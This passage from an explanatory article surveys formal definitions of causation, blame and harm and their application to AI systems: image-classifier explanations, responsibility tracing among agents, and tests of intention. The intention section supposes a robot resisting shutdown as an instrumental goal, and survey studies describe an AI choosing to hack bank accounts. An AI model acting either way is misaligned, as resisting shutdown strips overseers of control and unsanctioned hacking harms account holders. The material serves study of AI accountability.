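The test handles other examples less well. Sander Beckers gave them the case of a student who studies to get good grades, which will in turn get him a job. Either the grades or the job would have been reason enough to study. The test wrongly concludes that the student did not intend to get the job, because holding the grades fixed already guarantees it. They repaired this by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment. The test then gives the right answer, but it is hard to see why anybody would have included the variable without already knowing that answer.

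### When the outcome seems certain

Blameworthiness is 0 whenever the agent is sure that no available action would change the probability of the outcome. This has awkward results in two well-known cases.

The first example is adapted from one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969. Jones poisons Smith. Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not used the poison. Smith would have died either way, so the poisoning is not a but-for cause. It is still an actual cause under the HP definition, because Black never stepped in, and if we hold that fact fixed, Smith survives without the poison. If Jones knew nothing about Black, Jones believed that Smith would die only if poisoned, and is therefore highly blameworthy.

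But if Jones was certain that Black would step in and succeed, Jones has blameworthiness 0 for a deliberate killing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accepted this. They compared Jones to someone who votes for a candidate whom the army will install whatever the result, and added that nobody can really be certain of such things. The comparison is not very convincing, since there is nothing wrong with voting for the candidate. A better defense is that Jones still caused the death and intended it. But without a rule for combining causation, intention and blameworthiness, we cannot tell how much moral responsibility Jones bears.

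The other case is overfishing, where the agents' certainty is realistic. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes a version in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, sees no point in holding back, and overfishes too. Together they wipe out the fish, but each fisherman has blameworthiness close to 0. We can't say that they should have believed something else, because they predicted correctly.

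Under the older measure, each fisherman still has a degree of responsibility of 1/91, because ninety others would have to hold back before his own catch decided the outcome.

### Dividing blame in a group

Friedenberg and Halpern kept the 2018 formula but applied it to what the group could have done together. The fishermen might have installed sensors to monitor catches, or lobbied for legal limits. The group's blameworthiness depends on how much such a step would have lowered the chance of disaster, discounted for how hard it would have been to organize. The group bears little blame if no two fishermen speak the same language, because coordination is then extremely difficult, but a lot if an easily organized system of fines would have worked.

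They then divided the group's blame among its members under three requirements:

- The members' blame adds up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the members makes no difference.
- If a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another, that member gets at least as much blame in the first scenario.

Only the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, meets all three. Each member's blame is the average amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that member joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

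Suppose Ann alone could have reduced the chance of a harm by 0.2, Ben alone could not have reduced it, and together they could have reduced it by 0.6, without either giving anything up. If Ann joins first, she adds 0.2 and Ben adds 0.4. If Ben joins first, he adds 0 and Ann adds 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, Ann's blameworthiness is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.2. By the same method, 100 identical fishermen with a group blameworthiness of 0.9 would get 0.009 each.

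Friedenberg and Halpern worked through a larger example, in which a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes. In the basic case, a member who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that each person who applied social pressure would raise those chances by 5 percentage points at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The other rows change one detail:

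| Case | Group's blame | Her blame |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group's blame decreases but hers increases slightly, because her own vote matters more. Even the member who voted yes gets some blame, since she could have pressured her colleagues.

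This answers the overfishing problem only if someone can estimate how hard coordination would have been and what it would have achieved. Friedenberg and Halpern thought it might be impossible to fully model how groups organize, so the analyst has to supply those estimates directly. They also acknowledged a more basic objection from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavor of a stew. The flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient accounts for a definite portion of it. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that individual blame add up to the group's.

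### Beckers's rival definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers objected to the 2018 account with another firing squad example. All ten marksmen have live bullets, and each is sure that the others will shoot. No single marksman can change the prisoner's chances, so under that account nobody is responsible, which Beckers found unacceptable. Friedenberg and Halpern's method helps only if the marksmen could have agreed to refuse.

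Under Beckers's definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's act caused it and the agent believed that some alternative would have done one of two things:

- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent would be a cause of it.

All ten marksmen are responsible because each could have avoided being one of the killers. He could have refused to shoot, although this would not have saved the prisoner. The same reasoning applies to Jones if he knew about Black. If Jones had not poisoned Smith, Smith would still have died, but not from poison.

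Beckers put the probability of the outcome first because of a case involving a bomb. An assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that another assassin will set it off. Turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain. Because of how the detonators are wired, his chance of causing the explosion is 0.4 if he turns the switch on and 0.6 if he leaves it off. An earlier definition by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees depends only on whether an agent minimized the chance of being a cause, so it would clear him for turning the switch on.

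An AI system can easily meet the definition, because Beckers counts any action that results from the correct operation of the system's program as under its control. The definition also ignores the downsides of the alternatives, which Beckers left for a later theory of blame, so Bob would be responsible for Tom's death even if saving Tom meant dying himself. Beckers's graded version adds the reduction in the chance of the outcome to a weight α times the reduction in the chance of causing it. For the ten marksmen, the chance of the outcome never changes, so each one's degree of responsibility is α, and Beckers did not say what α should be.

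### How people judge responsibility

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (2015), Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum compared the formula 1/(k + 1) with the judgments of 208 people in the United States. They created 170 scenarios in which a committee of three or five politicians voted on a policy, varying the members' parties, how they voted and how many votes the policy needed to pass. Each participant saw 17 scenarios and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible particular members were for the result.

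Participants rated a committee member as more responsible the closer that member came to deciding the result, as the formula predicts. But they also gave more responsibility to members who voted differently from the rest of the committee, and more to members who voted for a policy that passed than to members who voted against one that failed.

*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller analysis. A model combined the formula with two other factors, the number of people who voted for the result and how surprising the member's vote was. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the average ratings. With the other factors held fixed, raising the formula's value from 1/5 to 1 added only about 11 points out of 100 to the rating. The formula seems to match people's judgments of who is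 more responsible, but not of how much more.

In a separate experiment, 40 people rated how important a vote was. The formula gives a 1 both to a lone yes vote that is enough to pass a policy and to one of five yes votes that are all needed, but people rated the lone vote about 22 points higher.

People also consider influence when they judge responsibility. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, asked 50 people about votes in a five-member club where some members could see how another had voted. Members who knew that others could see their vote received an average responsibility rating of 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for members who neither saw another member's vote nor influenced anyone. Whether the members who saw the vote copied it made no clear difference to the ratings.

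Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies in Britain and the United States on how people divide causality and blame between humans and AI. In each story, somebody loses money because a human or an AI hacks bank accounts. Two of the studies, with about 160 people each, varied who chose the crime and who carried it out. The average ratings out of 100 were:

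| Story | Causality: human | Causality: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

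In a simple model of the stories where one party gives an instruction and the other hacks, the instruction and the hack are both but-for causes of the loss, so each has degree of responsibility 1. The ratings are closer to blameworthiness, because someone who orders a hack makes the loss much more likely than someone who merely asks for money. But neither measure explains why people blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggested that people see an AI as less free to refuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula could represent this by giving the AI fewer alternatives or assigning a higher cost to refusal.

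Another study added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause and rated the user lower than before, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money. The user's average causality rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system, and the average blame rating was 28, compared with 50. Splitting the AI into two components would leave the user's degree of responsibility at 1.

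## How have these definitions been used on AI systems?

Researchers have applied Halpern's definitions to AI systems to explain single decisions, trace failures among agents that work together, and judge when a system harmed someone or intended an outcome. These uses all require a causal model of the system, which is much easier to get for some systems than for others.

### Explaining a decision

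The explanation of an event depends on what the listener already knows. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match to start, the match explains the fire to someone who saw the lightning, but someone who saw neither needs to hear about both.

Halpern's definition captures this with a set of contexts, the ones the listener considers possible. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out its conditions. One or more events explain an outcome if:

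- making them happen would produce the outcome in every context in the set;
- wherever they and the outcome both occur, at least one of them is a cause of the outcome or part of one;
- no smaller group of events would do;
- they and the outcome occur together in at least one context in the set.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to neural networks that label photographs. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, which is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked with a fixed color. The outcome variable is 1 if the network still gives the photograph its original label. An explanation is a set of pixels that preserves this label when all other pixels are masked, provided that no smaller part of the set would also preserve it.

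This causal model is very simple because masking one pixel does not change any other, and there are no variables between the pixels and the label. Freezing variables, which distinguished Suzy's throw from Billy's, therefore makes no difference.

An image with about 50,000 pixels has too many sets of pixels to check them all, so Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, finds an approximate answer. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of them. A rectangle that preserves the label by itself gets a degree of responsibility of 1, and one that does so only together with one other gets 1/2. ReX then cuts up the responsible rectangles in the same way until the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels. It repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results to rank the pixels. Finally, it starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels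 in order of rank until the label returns. The number of network runs grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels.

The researchers compared ReX with eight other tools by using each tool's ranking to reveal pixels in the same way. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the average share of the image needed to restore the label was:

| Tool | ResNet50 network | ViT network | ConvNeXt network |
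|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image. Grad-CAM took about 4, but unlike ReX, it needs access to the inside of the network.

A smaller explanation is not always closer to what a person would point to. In two other image collections, people had outlined the main objects. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's pixels fell inside the outlines in one collection, about twice the share of any other tool. In the other collection, ReX's share was 62%, below Grad-CAM's 67% and LIME's 65%.

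Kelly and Chockler found a more basic limit. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels changed the label to "newt". The explanation holds when everything else is masked, but not always when other parts of the image are visible. A small explanation can also restore the label without restoring the network's confidence. In another photograph, the network's confidence in the label "washbasin" was 60% for the whole image but only 4% for the explanation alone. Across three networks, ReX needed about 4% of the image to restore the label, compared with 14% for LIME. ReX needed about 53% to also restore the original confidence and ensure that removing those pixels changed the label.

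Explanation is harder when the inputs affect the decision through intermediate steps. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. But Alice never failed a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed, a man in her place would have got the loan. Her gender is therefore a cause under the HP definition. SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction among its inputs, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit.

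A large model has too many sets of facts to try freezing each one. Urbaniak and colleagues' method draws such sets at random, measures how much the outcome depends on the candidate cause in each, and averages the results into a score. They proved that, under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The method agreed with the HP definition in all ten of their basic checks, and it worked on models too large for an exact search to finish within an hour. But if the dependence appears in only one rare set, random draws will probably miss it, so in the worst case sampling takes at least as much computation as an exact search.

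### Tracing a failure to one of several agents

In 2017 Natasha Alechina, Halpern and Brian Logan applied the definitions to teams. They turned a team's plan into a causal model and calculated each agent's degree of responsibility and blame for the plan's failure. Today's teams of AI agents often have no fixed plan, but they leave a record of messages.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, used such records to trace accidents. Their system works as follows:

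1. **Record.** Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect each message should have. The system seals the messages in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. **Trace.** After a bad outcome, the system follows the citations backward to find the messages that led to it. Each message becomes a variable that is either present or absent. A message that an agent should have sent but didn't, such as an order to halt, also gets a variable.
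3. **Filter.** The system drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. **Grade.** It applies the 2015 HP definition to the remaining messages. Each cause gets the grade 1/(number of messages in the cause + number of variables frozen), and an agent's degree of responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. If two commands were each enough to cause an injury, the two together are the cause and each sender gets 1/2.
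5. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without the cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls.
6. **Judge.** It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both helped to cause the outcome and broke a duty that someone had registered in advance.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, with deliberately added faults, and on simulated robot accidents modeled on 42 public accident reports. They measured the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, so lower is better:

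| Method | Mathematics teams | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to find the culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

The fourth row matters most for Halpern's definitions. Without the duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics teams than removing one step at a time, and worse on the robot accidents than asking a language model. Adding the duties helped partly because the answers Du and Chen counted as correct also took duties into account and used the same formula for responsibility. The perfect score on robot accidents therefore shows that the software calculates what they intended, but not that a court would reach the same verdicts.

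Some results depend less on the formula. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

Du and Chen also showed that a malicious agent can manipulate the degree of responsibility. The attacker causes harm only if an innocent agent has sent a certain routine message, which makes that message a real but-for cause of the harm. In 600 trials of two such attacks, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility always rose to 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty. This protection depends on the list of duties, however. When Du and Chen changed the duties and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on culpability changed in about 70% of cases.

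The calculation time doubles with each additional message that might be a cause. The system can handle about eight such messages in one second, so an hour would be enough for about 20. The method also needs to rerun the incident. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models.

Audita grades agents without dividing responsibility into shares. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides it using the Shapley value, as Friedenberg and Halpern had done for groups. In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If both had braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. The chance of a crash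 would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the responsibility to be divided is 0.88.

Braking by the first car reduces the chance of a crash by 0.8 if the second car does not brake, and by 0.48 if it does. The first car's share of the responsibility is the average of these, 0.64, and the same method gives the second car a share of 0.24. The car with the better grip gets more responsibility because it could have done more to prevent the crash.

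Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, objected that measures based on actual causation and the Shapley value tend to assign blame to whoever contributes most to a task. They preferred to judge an AI system by what it should have known. In their scheme, an AI makes the decisions it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. If it makes a wrong decision without referring it, the AI and whoever designed the referral rule are responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake, because the AI should have considered that asking might help.

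That last verdict separates responsibility from causation, and Qi and colleagues admitted that this may seem counterintuitive. Their objection is also weaker against Halpern's work as a whole than against the Shapley value alone. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can already use the beliefs an agent should have had, and under Audita an agent isn't culpable just for contributing a lot.

### When does an AI system harm someone?

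On a purely counterfactual account, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, rejected this account because of cases like this one. A military drone has to decide whether to bomb one of two neighboring camps. One holds refugees and the other holds rebels who are about to kill them, but the drone does not know which is which. It bombs the refugees by mistake. The rebels would have killed them anyway, so on the counterfactual account the drone did not harm them.

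The case has the same structure as Suzy and Billy. The rebels' attack never took place, and if we hold that fact fixed, the refugees survive without the bombing. The bombing is therefore an actual cause of their deaths. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, an act harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The person ends up worse off than some default level of well-being.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

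The analyst has to choose the default. Suppose an AI system misses a tumor that a human doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family might set the default at what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital might argue that the system is more accurate overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under its policy of using it. Or suppose a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a much worse collision, and injures its driver, Bob. If the default is how a driver could expect to fare with a crash seconds away, Bob may be no worse off than the default, and then the car did not harm him. If the default is an ordinary safe journey, he is worse off, which meets the first condition for harm.

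Beckers and colleagues saw this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which defends a rival definition, criticizes a different kind of flexibility, which lets the analyst reach a verdict of harm by choosing which facts to hold fixed.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied whether an observer can work out how much harm an AI agent expects its decisions to cause. They assumed the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it. Their main result uses the counterfactual account that Beckers and colleagues rejected. An appendix gives a causal version, citing Beckers and colleagues, but this version has no default level of well-being and does not hold any facts fixed.

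Suppose an AI's chosen treatment helps 70% of patients and the standard treatment helps 80%. At least 10% of patients must have done badly on the AI's treatment when the standard one would have helped them. The figure can't exceed 30%, because only 30% did badly on the AI's treatment. The observer can therefore put bounds on the agent's expectation without examining its internal workings. The formula printed in the paper gives 50% to 70% here, which is impossible. It seems to use the chance that the AI's treatment succeeds instead of the chance that it fails.

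### What does an AI agent intend?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test of intention checks whether an agent would still have acted if the act had made no difference to the outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, pointed out that under this test an agent can intend something it does not believe it can influence. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. They proved that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

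For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he could get the money without the fire, he would not start it, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

The test also covers steps toward a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee may resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. If it were certain to stay on, it would have no reason to resist, so by this test it intends to stay on, even though nobody gave it that goal. Safety researchers call such aims *instrumental goals*, and worry about them because very different final goals could lead to the same ones.

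Ward and colleagues also gave a version of the test that uses only behavior, which they applied to language models and to agents trained by trial and error. An experimenter guarantees the outcome and observes whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions are equivalent only if the agent always adapts optimally and never changes its behavior for any other reason, which is a strong assumption for current AI. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes finding a generally accepted formal definition of intention as an open problem.

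### Where does the causal model come from?

An image classifier is the easiest case, because anyone who can run it can carry out every intervention in the model and see the result. Physical systems usually need more work. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) studied why a robot spills when it pours from one container to another. They ran many simulated trials, used an algorithm to learn which variables affect which, and trained neural networks to estimate the probabilities. They then used a probabilistic extension of the HP definition to find what caused a particular spill and what change could prevent it, such as using a wider container.

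| Application | Source of the causal model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | The network's responses to masked images | Leaves out how the network works inside |
| Urbaniak and colleagues' method | A model trained on data | Different models can fit the same data |
| Audita | Signed messages and their citations | Misses influence outside the record |
| Cars on snow | Written by hand | Needs the probabilities in advance |
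| Robot pouring | Simulated trials | Reality may differ from the simulation |

Tests of intention are harder still, because they require the agent's own model of the world. Bellot and colleagues showed that behavior may not reveal this model. They constructed two possible models for a medical AI, both consistent with everything an observer could see in the original environment. When the patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the two models lead the AI to recommend opposite treatments.

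Most of the evidence so far comes from test cases. Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on public collections of photographs, and other researchers have tried it on brain scans. Maldonado and colleagues describe a project that used the HP definition to diagnose drone failures from flight logs. Urbaniak and colleagues went furthest toward commercial use by applying their method to a deployed valuation model trained on millions of data points. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or commercial systems in use.

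Du and Chen intend Audita's verdicts as evidence for courts, insurers and regulators, not as a division of legal liability. They write that the EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events so that people can trace what happened. But The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
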